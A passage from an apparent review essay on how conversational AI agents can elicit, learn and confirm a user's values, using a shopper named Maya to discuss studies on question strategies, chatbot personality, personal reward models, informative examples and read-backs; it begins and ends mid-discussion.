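The multiple-choice strategy used the same three questions with ready-made answers. The social options included other people's roles and how often the participant was in touch with them. The contextual options covered distance, weather, timing and past behaviour. For values, participants chose from a published list of nine, including security, self-respect, and fun and enjoyment in life. The main risk of a fixed list is that it may leave out a value the user holds. For example, none of the nine would fit Maya's concern for animals.

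At the end, the chatbot produced a summary by inserting each person's answers into a template. Participants rated the summary's accuracy and completeness, and filled in questionnaires about the conversation and their emotions at that moment. The table shows the average scores, where a higher score means more of the quality measured.

| Measure | Exploratory | Focused | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
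| Dialogue experience (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Completeness of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Guilt (1 to 5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Shame (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Authentic pride (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

### Which strategy people preferred

People rated their experience lower with exploratory questions than with focused ones. Using a regression that held factors such as motivation constant, Chen and colleagues estimated that exploratory questions lowered the rating by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale (b = −0.41). The researchers suggest that open why-questions take more time and thought.

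That figure is larger than the gap in the table because it describes only part of the sample. Among participants with a bachelor's degree or more, the exploratory conversation scored 4.02 and the focused one 4.42. Among those with only a high school education, the exploratory conversation scored higher than the focused one (4.43 against 4.25), and multiple choice scored highest at 4.55. The high school groups were small, with 17 people in the exploratory conversation and 24 in the focused one. The reversal is a reason to test questions on a varied group of users, but the evidence is too weak to justify assigning strategies by education. Terms such as "contextual aspects" may remind some people of an exam.

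People found multiple choice as pleasant as the focused questions, but they rated the resulting summary as less complete, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. They rated it about as accurate as the others. The lists also sometimes led people to choose answers that made little sense. For example, one participant whose goal was to go to the gym, and whose obstacle was being ill, chose "contact frequency" as a factor.

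These are people's own judgments of a short summary. Nobody checked whether an agent that used the answers would give better support, which is the purpose of asking.

### What the questions brought out

Chen and colleagues also coded whether each written answer added anything the participant had not already told the chatbot. In the exploratory conversations, 83% of answers to the opening question did, as did 62% of answers to "Why is it important to you?" and 79% of answers to the question about feelings. The share fell to 27% for the final "Why is that?" By then people may have run out of reasons, grown tired, or lost track of what "that" referred to.

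For the focused questions, the shares were 82% for social aspects, 56% for context and 51% for values. Chen and colleagues conclude that specific questions are better at getting specific information. Of the new answers to the question about values, 30% named a value, compared with an average of about 15% across the exploratory questions.

The picture changes if one counts whole conversations. Multiplying the published percentages gives the approximate number of new mentions per 100 conversations.

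| Topic of the new information | Exploratory, all four questions | Focused, the one question on that topic |
|---|---|---|
| Social aspects | 8 | 39 |
| Context | 12 | 15 |
| Values | 27 | 15 |

Laddering brought out more values overall because the chatbot asked "why" twice, but it needed four questions and made the conversation less pleasant. The focused strategy's clearest advantage was in drawing out social information, which people rarely volunteered. The comparison is rough because the researchers coded each focused answer only for its own topic, so a value mentioned while talking about family would not count.

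When the chatbot directly asked people which personal values lay behind a choice, only about one in seven named a value they hadn't already mentioned. Designers therefore usually can't rely on one direct question to fill in the rest of a user's values.

Besides values, the coding found seven other useful topics in what people told the chatbot, including duties to others, practical outcomes, and constraints such as health problems. Some of these seemed to lead to values. Among people whose first answer was about a norm or obligation, 40% went on to mention a value when the chatbot asked why it was important, compared with 29% of those whose first answer was about practical outcomes. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest asking first about a person's difficulties and preferences, then about outcomes and obligations, and last about values. The percentages come from small subgroups of about 75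 conversations, and nobody has tested the suggested order.

Very open questions can also lead people to answer a different question from the one intended. About 15% of exploratory answers explained why the participant had set the goal, not why they might fail to keep to it. If an agent asked Maya "Why is it important to you?" after she bought the cheapest chicken, she might talk about animal welfare instead of her purchase.

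### Guilt, shame and a missing comparison

After the focus groups, the researchers expected open why-questions to cause more guilt and shame than the other strategies, but they detected no difference. Shame-proneness, a person's general tendency to feel shame, did predict both emotions. Participants had reported it in a questionnaire beforehand, and each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more guilt and shame after the conversation.

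The experiment doesn't show that the focus groups were wrong or that the wording of a question hardly matters. Every strategy asked about values or tried to reach them, so without a group that talked only about practical matters, the experiment can't show whether asking about values makes people feel guilty. The focus groups had also objected largely to phrases that sounded like criticism, while the experiment compared different formats for fairly neutral questions and included nothing like the loaded question about comfort and health.

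The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Guilt averaged 3.02 after exploratory questions and 2.74 after multiple choice, which is the expected direction. With an average of 78 people per strategy and answers that varied this much, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 to 0.5 points between two groups. It also didn't measure emotions before the conversation, so it can't show whether guilt rose in any group.

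The setting may have softened people's reactions, as Chen notes in her dissertation. Participants talked about difficulties they expected to have. An agent that presents evidence of something the user did yesterday may well provoke a stronger response.

Authentic pride, the kind people take in their own effort and achievement, did differ: it was 0.28 points lower after exploratory questions than after focused ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that repeated why-questions seemed to challenge the importance of the person's goal. That fits the idea from the focus groups that people hear a request for reasons as a demand for justification, though the effect is modest and the explanation is a guess.

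Together, the two studies give designers reason to worry less about whether a question is open or closed and more about what its wording implies. They also support making agents gentle by default, because an agent seldom knows which users are prone to shame, and those users are the most likely to feel bad after a conversation that others find harmless.

### Tone and personality

The focus groups wanted a style that suits the user, which raises the question of how much personality an agent should have. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested this with 150 adults in the United States, who had up to ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each participant used one version of the chatbot, which had a low, medium or high level of all five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness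 and emotional stability. Participants rated their version on six qualities, including trust, enjoyment and likeability.

The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six qualities. It reliably beat the high version on only two, likeability (a median of 4.8 against 4.3 out of 5) and perceived intelligence (4.6 against 4.0). Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, with ratings highest in the middle. The averages for trust and the other three qualities fit that shape, but the difference between medium and high could be due to chance.

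The low version is also an odd baseline. All five traits moved together, so it was designed to be less organised, less friendly and less emotionally stable, as well as plain and businesslike. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that Maya would prefer a chatty agent to a terse, competent one.

Rahman and Desai also examined whether people prefer an agent whose personality resembles their own. Closer matches went with higher ratings on all six qualities, but most of that link disappeared once the analysis controlled for which version people had used. Matching then explained only about 2.5% more of the variation in trust, and that result was borderline. Many participants were simply closest to the medium version. The earlier research they review is also mixed. These findings are a weak basis for building a personality profile of Maya from her messages, particularly when the agent could offer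 her a setting instead.

These results may not carry over to an alignment dialogue, because an agent planning a day in New York never has to mention that the user broke a resolution. The study also measured impressions and did not examine whether a friendlier agent gives less accurate answers, so designers have to check that separately. A moderate tone that the user can change seems a reasonable default, though the choice itself is still untested.

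Researchers who study conversation also use "alignment" to mean the way speakers adapt to each other as they talk, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from their own use of the term. Speakers tend to settle on the same words for the same thing and may even copy each other's posture. An agent can adapt in this way too. If Maya says "better eggs", the agent can use her phrase, which sounds less like a questionnaire than "your animal welfare values". But the agent could use her words without understanding what she means by them, and still order eggs from caged hens.

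### A poor conversation and a better one

The evidence supports asking a specific question about a specific choice, leaving room for the user's own words, and asking about values only if the answer would change what the agent does. One randomised experiment supports the format, but the evidence for the wording is weaker because it comes mostly from the 13 people in the focus groups.

Suppose Maya replaces the free-range chicken in her basket with the cheapest one. In a poor conversation, the agent writes, "You chose the cheapest chicken again, even though you told me animal welfare matters to you. Why?" Maya replies that it was cheaper. The agent asks why that is important to her, and she says that she has a budget, like everyone else. "Does that mean saving money matters more to you than the animals?" it asks. She tells it to forget the whole thing, and the agent records thrift as her most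 important value.

In the better conversation, the agent writes: "You swapped the free-range chicken for the standard one. Should I plan for that next week too? Tell me if it was the price, the amount or something else, or skip this." Maya explains that friends are coming to dinner, so she needs twice as much, and the free-range chicken would have taken her over her 5 euros. The agent replies that free-range thighs for the same number of people would cost 4 euros extra, and asks whether she wants those or the standard chicken. She takes the thighs. The agent then asks one more question so it can choose between labels in future: "When you pay extra for meat, what do you most want the money to change?" Maya says she wants the animals to have been outside.

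The new opening describes the swap without "again" or "even though", because focus group participants disliked having their lapses pointed out. It also gives a reason for the question, since some of them had been confused about what they were being asked. Neither change makes the message much longer.

Offering a few likely reasons and space for a different answer combines two of the experiment's strategies. Chen and colleagues propose this kind of hybrid, and Chen suggests that people could either write their own answer or ask for ideas. The space matters here because the agent would not have learned about the dinner from "price" or "amount" alone. Letting Maya skip the question leaves her in control, but she might skip it every time.

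The agent also offers Maya chicken thighs as an alternative before it asks about anything deeper. Participants wanted this kind of alternative, and it shows Maya that her answer had some effect. In the poor conversation, she answered two questions and got nothing in return.

The agent asks about values last, by asking what Maya wants her money to achieve. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking about the outcomes people hope for may be a good way to learn their values. This also avoids making her rank money against animals, when her limit of 5 euros already shows how she balances them. Her answer lets the agent prefer a label that guarantees outdoor access over one that only concerns feed.

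Nobody has tested this conversation, so a designer should expect to revise it. The designer can look through the logs for places where it fails. Users may repeat an earlier answer in different words, explain their goal when the agent asked about an exception, or type "whatever" to stop the questions. To decide which questions to cut, the designer can count how often each one brings out something new, as the Delft researchers did. In their experiment, the question to cut would have been the last "why".

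## Learning values from reactions to concrete choices

Maya could tell her agent that she wants food from animals that were allowed outside. She would probably struggle to say how much that is worth to her in a week when she also needs cheese and washing powder. Many people don't know until they see a basket with a price on it. An agent can instead show the person two or three options, see which one they choose, and ask what made the difference.

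### Why an option can succeed where a question fails

Psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic have long argued that people often build a preference on the spot, from the options and trade-offs in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool that turns aspects of style into visible controls, combines this idea with an old rule of interface design that people recognise what they want more easily than they recall and describe it.

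*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics to identify when an agent can simply ask shoppers what they want. Shoppers already know their preferences for some features, such as size or budget, so asking is enough. For other features, they recognise what they want only when they see real options. They can't judge a third group even with the product in hand, because they lack the necessary knowledge. Animal welfare mostly belongs in this third group, since two boxes of eggs look the same however the hens lived. Showing Maya both boxes won't help unless the agent also explains what each label guarantees.

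In one test of this approach, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone wanted help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. But these figures may overstate how much the examples helped, because any written answer counted as a preference and no comparison group was simply asked the question again. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for everyone, so it seems wise to offer "show me" and "explain" as options next to each question.

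Options also help people start a conversation. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) studied 12 people who were bored with their social media feeds, and all 12 clicked a suggested option in the first round instead of typing. The paper proposes offering options first and free text later, which may limit the gaps that fixed lists left in the Delft experiment.

Many models still ask clarifying questions when they should offer concrete options. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which. The user realises what would suit only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The researchers told two small models to help simulated users discover such wishes. One offered concrete options and improved (from 35.2% to 39.0% of the discoverable wishes in creative writing). The other mostly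 asked clarifying questions and got worse (from 45.6% to 40.0% in drawing). This result is partly due to the researchers' design, because the simulated users could not answer open questions about wishes they had not yet formed. A test with 75 crowdworkers is better evidence. The models trained to switch between exploring and refining left people more satisfied and saved them time.

### Matching the reply to the user's stage of thought

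Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, turn this into a general argument about alignment. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes in a flood. The MIT group argues that AI systems behave like the broom when they treat an early, half-formed request as a complete order. Clarifying questions don't fully solve this, because asking them assumes that the user has a fixed goal and has only left out some details.

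The paper names three ways this can go wrong. The system may act before the user has worked out what she wants. She may feel satisfied at the time but end up worse off. An early suggestion may also anchor her, so that she never considers alternatives she would have liked better.

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose that the system identify the kind of task and the stages people usually go through, estimate which stage the user is in, and choose a reply to suit it. The system should show the user this estimate and let her go back. If Maya writes "something nicer for Sunday", her agent could offer two or three dinners at different prices. If she writes "add 500 grams of free-range thighs", it should add them. When the stage is unclear, the agent uses a calculation much like Horvitz's to decide whether to ask.

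Matching replies to stages takes effort, and Jo and colleagues concede that people like quick answers and may find the extra steps paternalistic. They say long-term user studies are needed to find the right amount of friction. The case for the extra steps is stronger when an agent spends money, because a bad draft is easier to discard than a purchase is to return. The paper offers an argument and a research agenda but no user trial. Jo and colleagues tested two existing training methods on realistic requests and found that one, CollabLLM, often delivered polished results too early. Kim and colleagues criticize the same model for asking too many clarifying questions, so designers should probably test a model on their own tasks before accepting either criticism.

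### How reactions become a personal reward model

Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law at the University of Waterloo built a system that goes all the way from reactions to a stored model of one person's values. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. They first described it in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and then, more briefly, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), published at the AI conference IJCAI. The dialogue has five steps:

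1. The user names a value, such as "respectful".
2. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows the user the most typical recording from each group. She says in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she relies on and suggests others. For example, it might guess that the agent should stay in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up garbage matters too. The user confirms or corrects the guess. If her definition has changed, she can go back and explain the first recordings again.
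4. The model judges a second set of recordings, and the system asks her about the one it is least sure of. It adds her answer and repeats this until its uncertainty falls below a set level.
5. The whole conversation becomes the reward model. A language model receives it together with a new recording and outputs whether this user would call the behaviour respectful.

The system measures uncertainty in the fourth step as:

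U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9 and the case is worth asking about. With 0.99 and 0.01, U is only 0.02.

The personal part of this reward model is a transcript that the user could read, unlike a reward model that stores her tastes as numbers. Maya would comment on baskets instead of recordings. After four baskets, the agent might say that she seems to care about animals' outdoor access, and ask whether the length of their journey to slaughter also matters to her.

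### What the two studies found

In the first study, 21 people from the university, aged 24 on average, watched a blue agent gather apples in a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They talked to the system for about 16 minutes about whether the agent was respectful, and then labelled 50 new scenes themselves. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should stay on course or swerve, a choice that affected who would be harmed. To save time, each person went through the loops in steps 3 and 4 at most once.

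Blair and colleagues used 20 of the labelled scenes to test how well each method predicted a person's judgments. One baseline, adapted from a method Kwon and colleagues published in 2022, gave a language model the person's explained examples without the reflective dialogue. The other baselines were small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person, with either one network per person or one for everybody.

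| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The respect scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing scores 50%. The driving scores are ordinary accuracy and come from networks that received a list of each dilemma's features.

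Reflection came with a gain of 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). The first result is fairly solid for its size, but the second study had only nine participants, too few to tell how large the gain is.

The network trained on everyone's answers did no better than guessing on respect, because people meant different things by the word. Their explanations drew on 12 features of the agent's behaviour, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others excused trespassing if a neighbour had done it first. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, and pooling their answers worked well there. An agent that serves people with similar views could therefore start from a shared default and focus its questions on the exceptions.

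The dialogue needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but it took a lot of time. At the pace people labelled the driving scenes, 30 labels would take about 7 minutes. The dialogue took more than 18 minutes and predicted their choices less well than the network trained on those labels, although the extra time was worthwhile for respect.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reflection. According to the 2024 paper, the baseline used only what people had said before they reflected, so the full system may have had more examples to learn from. The 2025 paper describes a baseline that includes the later examples, which would be a fairer comparison. The papers name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. Blair and colleagues did not train an agent with any of the reward models. With 68% accuracy, Maya's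 agent would misjudge about a third of cases, so it could suggest a basket but couldn't be trusted to buy one without Maya checking it first.

### Other ways to learn from reactions

The Waterloo system grew out of dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. That method usually combines many people's ratings into a single reward model, which can miss unusual tastes. By 2024, several groups had already tried to learn from one person's reactions.

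Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, had 135 people command three robot scouts in a game. The scouts had to cross an unknown map while balancing four goals, such as saving time and collecting gold. Only the player knew how much each goal counted, so the scouts had to infer it from which of their proposed moves the player accepted or rejected. The researchers compared the scouts' inferred ranking of the goals with the player's on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scouts reached 0.2 when they only made proposals, 0.4 when they added a one-sentence reason, and 0.5 when they explained the gains and costs in detail. The last two results did not differ reliably, and none of the explanations changed how much people trusted the scouts.

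The researchers had assigned the players their values, so the experiment shows how well a reaction conveys a value that someone already knows. It supports wording each option so that it states the tradeoff. If Maya rejects "chicken, 9 euros", the agent can't tell whether she dislikes the price, the cut or the brand. If she rejects "free-range, 3 euros more than standard", her reaction is much easier to interpret.

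In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the examples and questions itself, an approach they called generative active task elicitation. They divided 388 people among six methods and three topics: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a website should allow. Each person spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged new cases, and the model tried to predict their answers. In 6 of 10 comparisons, it predicted better with the new approach than from a paragraph people had written about their preferences. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on every topic, though not reliably on stealing bread. The generated examples did not consistently improve on the paragraph, which suggests that a good short question can sometimes replace an example.

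The email task best shows why examples matter. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. The rule was sincere, but the participant had not thought of universities. Similarly, Maya might write "always free-range" and then accept a barn-reared turkey at Christmas because the shop has nothing else.

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that shows the user three possible replies from a chatbot. The user praises, criticises or rewrites one, and the tool turns that reaction into a written principle and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. If Maya praised one basket for its pasture-raised eggs, her agent could write "prefer outdoor access to organic feed". Such a line is easier to find and edit than a remark in a long transcript, but it can also go beyond what she meant,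 so she has to be able to check it.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, a method for groups. It collects people's values on cards, each tied to a situation, and links two cards when people judge one wiser than the other for that situation. Maya, shopping for herself, has little need for other people's judgments. But tying values to situations would let her keep one rule for weekdays and another for when friends come to dinner.

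### Choosing an informative example

The agent learns something from an example only if the user could plausibly answer in more than one way. Suppose the agent thinks Maya's limit on paying extra for animal welfare is equally likely to be 1 euro or 5 euros per order, and it shows her two baskets that differ only in welfare and price.

| Extra cost of the higher-welfare basket | If her limit is 5 euros | If her limit is 1 euro | Information |
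|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 euros | She takes it | She takes it | 0 bits |
| 3 euros | She takes it | She declines | 1 bit |
| 6 euros | She declines | She declines | 0 bits |

The bits measure how much uncertainty an answer removes. Uncertainty, or entropy, is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the possibilities, and two equally likely ones give an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information from an answer is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. At 3 euros, Maya's choice shows which possibility is true, so the remaining entropy is zero and the agent gains the full bit.

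People also tap the wrong button or misread a label. If 10% of answers are wrong, a "yes" to the 3-euro basket makes the agent only 90% sure that her limit is 5 euros. The remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. A second answer to a similar question would bring the total to about 0.74 bits if the mistakes are independent. If Maya misunderstands the label both times, the second answer adds nothing.

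In theory, any extra cost between 1 and 5 euros would distinguish the two possibilities. An amount near the middle is safer because she is less likely to hesitate when the cost is well away from both limits. The comparison also fails if the more expensive basket contains a larger chicken, since she may want it for its size.

The Waterloo system asks about the case with the least predictable answer, which is a reasonable shortcut but can mislead. If Maya is torn between two baskets and picks at random, her answer is hard to predict but contains no information. *BED-LLM* (2025) accounts for such noise by estimating the expected information from each question. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, its recommendations scored higher than those from a rule that used unpredictability alone. *GUIDE* (2026) uses the same measure to choose among several kinds of question, including comparisons and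 questions about rules, and can also check one step ahead whether a question sets up a better one.

An answer that provides a full bit of information is still useless if it doesn't change what the agent does. If every higher-welfare product in the shop costs less than 1 euro extra in total, the agent should buy it whichever limit is right. *VISTA* (2026) therefore picks the questions that reveal most about a person's later choices and stops when further answers would add little, so some people get fewer questions than others. For Maya, that means comparing products she buys, at the shop's real prices. The arithmetic behind this rule is sound, but it needs realistic starting probabilities, and simulated users with film preferences are easier to question than a person who is cooking dinner. If the logs show Maya repeatedly answering "either is fine", the differences may be too small or she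 may not understand the labels.

### Finding a preference or creating one

If people build preferences from what they see, an agent that chooses what to show them may be creating the values it is meant to learn. The Waterloo interviews provide some evidence of this, as several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, sometimes considerably. Participants also labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from predicting views that the dialogue had just helped to form. The baseline, at least as the 2024 paper describes it, had only their earlier answers.

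Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People who had talked to the language model answered "yes" to each test case about as often as people who had only written a paragraph. This suggests that the conversations didn't push answers in one direction overall. But the comparison was between groups, so it would miss changes that cancel out, with some people becoming stricter and others more lenient.

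Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method. Their simulated users can only discover wishes they were already disposed to have. Real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

Creating a preference is not always a fault. If Maya has never heard that some hens spend their lives indoors, she has no earlier view of outdoor access for the agent to recover, and she may be glad that it came up. What matters is whether she would still hold the view later, with the facts in front of her and without the agent's prompting. (Whether an agent pushes her towards a view, on purpose or by accident, is a separate problem.)

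Retesting could answer part of this. Jo and colleagues suggest comparing people's satisfaction at the end of a conversation with their satisfaction some time later, and counting any drop as "false satisfaction". If Maya rates her new egg rule 6 out of 7 tonight and 4 a month later, her false satisfaction is 2 points. Jo and colleagues note that researchers rarely have such later data. In both the Waterloo experiments and those of Li and colleagues, each person answered questions in a single session.

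A user's answer might stay stable because the agent's suggestion had a lasting effect, so a better test would randomly vary what the agent suggests. Half of a group of new users would first hear about outdoor access, and the other half about transport times. A month later, everyone would choose between new baskets, with their own money and no suggestions. If both halves chose alike, the dialogue probably helped them express a preference they would have reached anyway. If each half still favoured the consideration it heard first, the dialogue had shaped the preference. If people's choices bore little relation to what they had said a month earlier, the agent would have stored a passing mood as a value.

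## Checking that the agent has understood

Suppose Maya tells her agent, "I'll pay up to 5 euros more per order for better eggs and meat," and the agent replies, "Got it!" The agent may have understood her, but it would have given the same reply if it had taken "better" to mean organic or concluded that she wants to spend the full 5 euros every week.

### What counts as evidence of understanding

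People face the same problem when they talk to each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how they solve it through grounding, which means establishing, with evidence, that they have understood each other. In this account, a contribution to a conversation usually has two phases, in which the speaker presents an utterance and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she begins to answer "no". Alan can tell from her first reply that she hasn't yet understood the question, and from her "no" that she now has, because it answers what he asked.

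"Got it" acknowledges Maya's request but doesn't show how the agent interpreted it, so she has nothing to check. Long and Chilton apply this distinction to agents with the example of a user who wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia for under 400 dollars, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work, and explains why it chose those airports. The user can correct the choice of airport only because the agent has said what it took "affordable" and "convenient" to mean.

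How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) describes Don, who is meeting Michael at a restaurant. Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the plan if he will be sitting at the bar anyway and doesn't much mind when Michael arrives. Likewise, Maya's agent can add a roll of kitchen paper without checking first, but it should check its understanding of a rule that will govern fifty orders a year. One check at set-up won't be enough indefinitely, either. Clark and Brennan describe people updating their common ground, the things they take each other to know, moment by moment.

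### How often models check

Language models do little of this work by default. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classified what each turn in logs of people talking to AI assistants did for mutual understanding. It found that the assistants asked for clarification significantly less often than the people had to repair a misunderstanding. The assistants also produced too many acknowledgements, which gave a false sense of understanding. In a comparison set of conversations between two people, reformulations made up only 4% of the acts and repairs 3%, less than when people talked to assistants. The conversations may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the assistants are.

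*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reviews several other studies with similar findings. They found that models rarely start a repair themselves and often assume common ground that isn't there.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared how people and models handled ambiguous phrases such as "the previous one" in task dialogues. People rarely asked what the other person meant. They acted on their best guess and sometimes had to clear up the confusion later. A model sometimes did ask, and offered the two possible meanings. Guessing is reasonable when a partner is watching and can object straight away, but Maya usually sees her agent's guesses only once the basket is full. Designers therefore need to build the check into the conversation rather than rely on the model's habits or copy people's.

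### Five forms of read-back

In a read-back, the agent states what it has understood so that the user can correct it. A read-back can take several forms, and what Maya can notice depends on the form.

| Form | What the agent writes | What she may catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | "I've added free-range eggs. Which bread this week?" | An obvious error, if she reads the first sentence | Almost nothing |
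| Explicit yes or no | "You want higher-welfare eggs and meat. Is that right?" | A wrong word or topic | One reply, which easily becomes automatic |
| Summary | "You'll pay up to 5 euros more per order for higher-welfare eggs and meat." | A wrong amount or a missing condition | Careful reading |
| Stated assumptions | "I'm assuming that free-range is good enough and that the 5 euros cover the whole order." | A gap that the agent knows it filled by guessing | More reading, and some thought |
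| Predicted action | "I would buy these eggs and skip that cheese, because your rule covers only eggs and meat." | A misunderstanding that shows up in a real choice | Looking up products, and it tests only the cases shown |

If a summary repeats Maya's own words, she will recognise them and agree, even if the agent would apply them wrongly. A predicted action shows how the agent interprets those words. If the agent predicts choosing the wrong eggs, Maya can tell immediately, even if she has never thought about how to define "higher-welfare".

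Some invented numbers show what this could be worth. If the agent misreads a share e of her statements, and she notices a share d of the errors in the read-back, then:

remaining errors = e × (1 − d)

Suppose the agent misreads 20% of statements, and Maya notices 50% of the errors in a summary and 80% of those in a predicted order. The last column gives the chance that at least one of five statements is still wrong, assuming the errors are independent.

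| Read-back | Errors she notices | Statements still misread | At least one of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 67% |
| Summary | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| Predicted order | 80% | 4% | 18% |

The predicted order removes 6 more errors per 100 statements than the summary does. If each error wastes a 6-euro chicken, that saves 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 euros per statement, so the longer message is worthwhile if Maya values the extra effort at less than 36 cents. It is much more worthwhile for a standing rule, because she checks the rule once and the error could recur every week.

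These figures depend on her reading the message. If half the time she taps "yes" without looking, she catches only 40% of the errors in the predicted order, and 12% of her statements remain misread. That is more than would remain if she read a summary properly. A designer can replace the invented rates with real ones by planting known mistakes in read-backs and counting how many of them volunteers catch.

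### When people confirm a mistake

In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) built an agent that checked almost everything it heard, but its user model still contained errors. The agent asked visually impaired people how they travelled, which values their choices served and where they needed help. In the first study, seven people spoke Czech while an experimenter typed their words into the system. In the second, eight people spoke English, and software transcribed their speech.

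The checking was laborious. In a sample dialogue from the first study, a user names independence as a value connected with searching for a tram stop. The agent asks whether the search affects independence, then whether the effect is positive or negative, then again whether it is positive, and finally repeats the whole result for approval. The first version scored an average of 38 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Berka and colleagues suspect that the score was low mainly because of the confirmations, which participants found slow and annoying.

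In the second study, the speech software turned "by foot" into "buy food", and some users confirmed such errors when the agent read them back. Berka and colleagues explain that people either didn't notice the mistake or couldn't be bothered to correct it. Other read-backs worked. When one participant began an answer with "well maybe", the agent took this for the name of an activity, and the participant rejected it. Read-backs also taught people what kind of answer the agent needed. At the start, some gave a destination's location when the agent asked how they would get there, and the read-backs helped them see the mistake. The two studies had 15 participants in all, too few to show how often people confirm errors.

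Berka and colleagues sorted the misunderstandings into four levels. Users could misunderstand the overall structure of the conversation, the concepts in a question, or how they were supposed to answer, and the agent could misunderstand their words. A misunderstanding at one level often caused another at the next. One participant didn't realize that the agent wanted either "positive" or "negative", and tried to answer "both".

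Asking users to confirm their own words does little to clear up a confused concept. When the agent asked which values swimming promoted, one participant said "presence of a friend", apparently meaning that a friend's company made swimming more appealing. If the agent had read that answer back, the participant would probably have confirmed it.

For the second study, the researchers simplified the questions. The agent asked about "routes" instead of "concretizations", used a simpler structure and offered a list of seven values. Participants were less confused, and the usability score rose to 60. The simpler questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the language and the way the agent took in speech, and recruited a new group. Still, it makes sense to fix a confusing question before adding another confirmation to it.

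### A month of conversation, read back as values

Most people can spot "buy food" if they are paying attention, but an agent's account of their values is harder to judge. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people respond to such accounts. They recruited 20 people, aged 23 on average, through personal and professional networks. Participants chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages. The researchers had told Day to act like a curious friend and had not mentioned values to it. Participants also filled in a 57-question survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which covers 19 values such as achievement and tradition.

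Each participant then went through an interview built around the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Its three stages test how people judge a system's attempts to extract, embody and explain their values.

In the extraction stage, the system turned the chats into a map of topics, about 110 per person, grouped under areas of life such as work and leisure. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages behind it. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, and several discovered connections between parts of their lives. The participants' main objection was that the map didn't distinguish between what they had talked about and what they cared about. One said that anyone who kept talking about their job would leave an impression based on the job, which was only part of their life.

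In the embodiment stage, the system answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were written by the participant as questions they would ask a potential friend. Participants rated four unlabelled answers to each question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| What the answer was based on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
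|---|---|---|---|
| The chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
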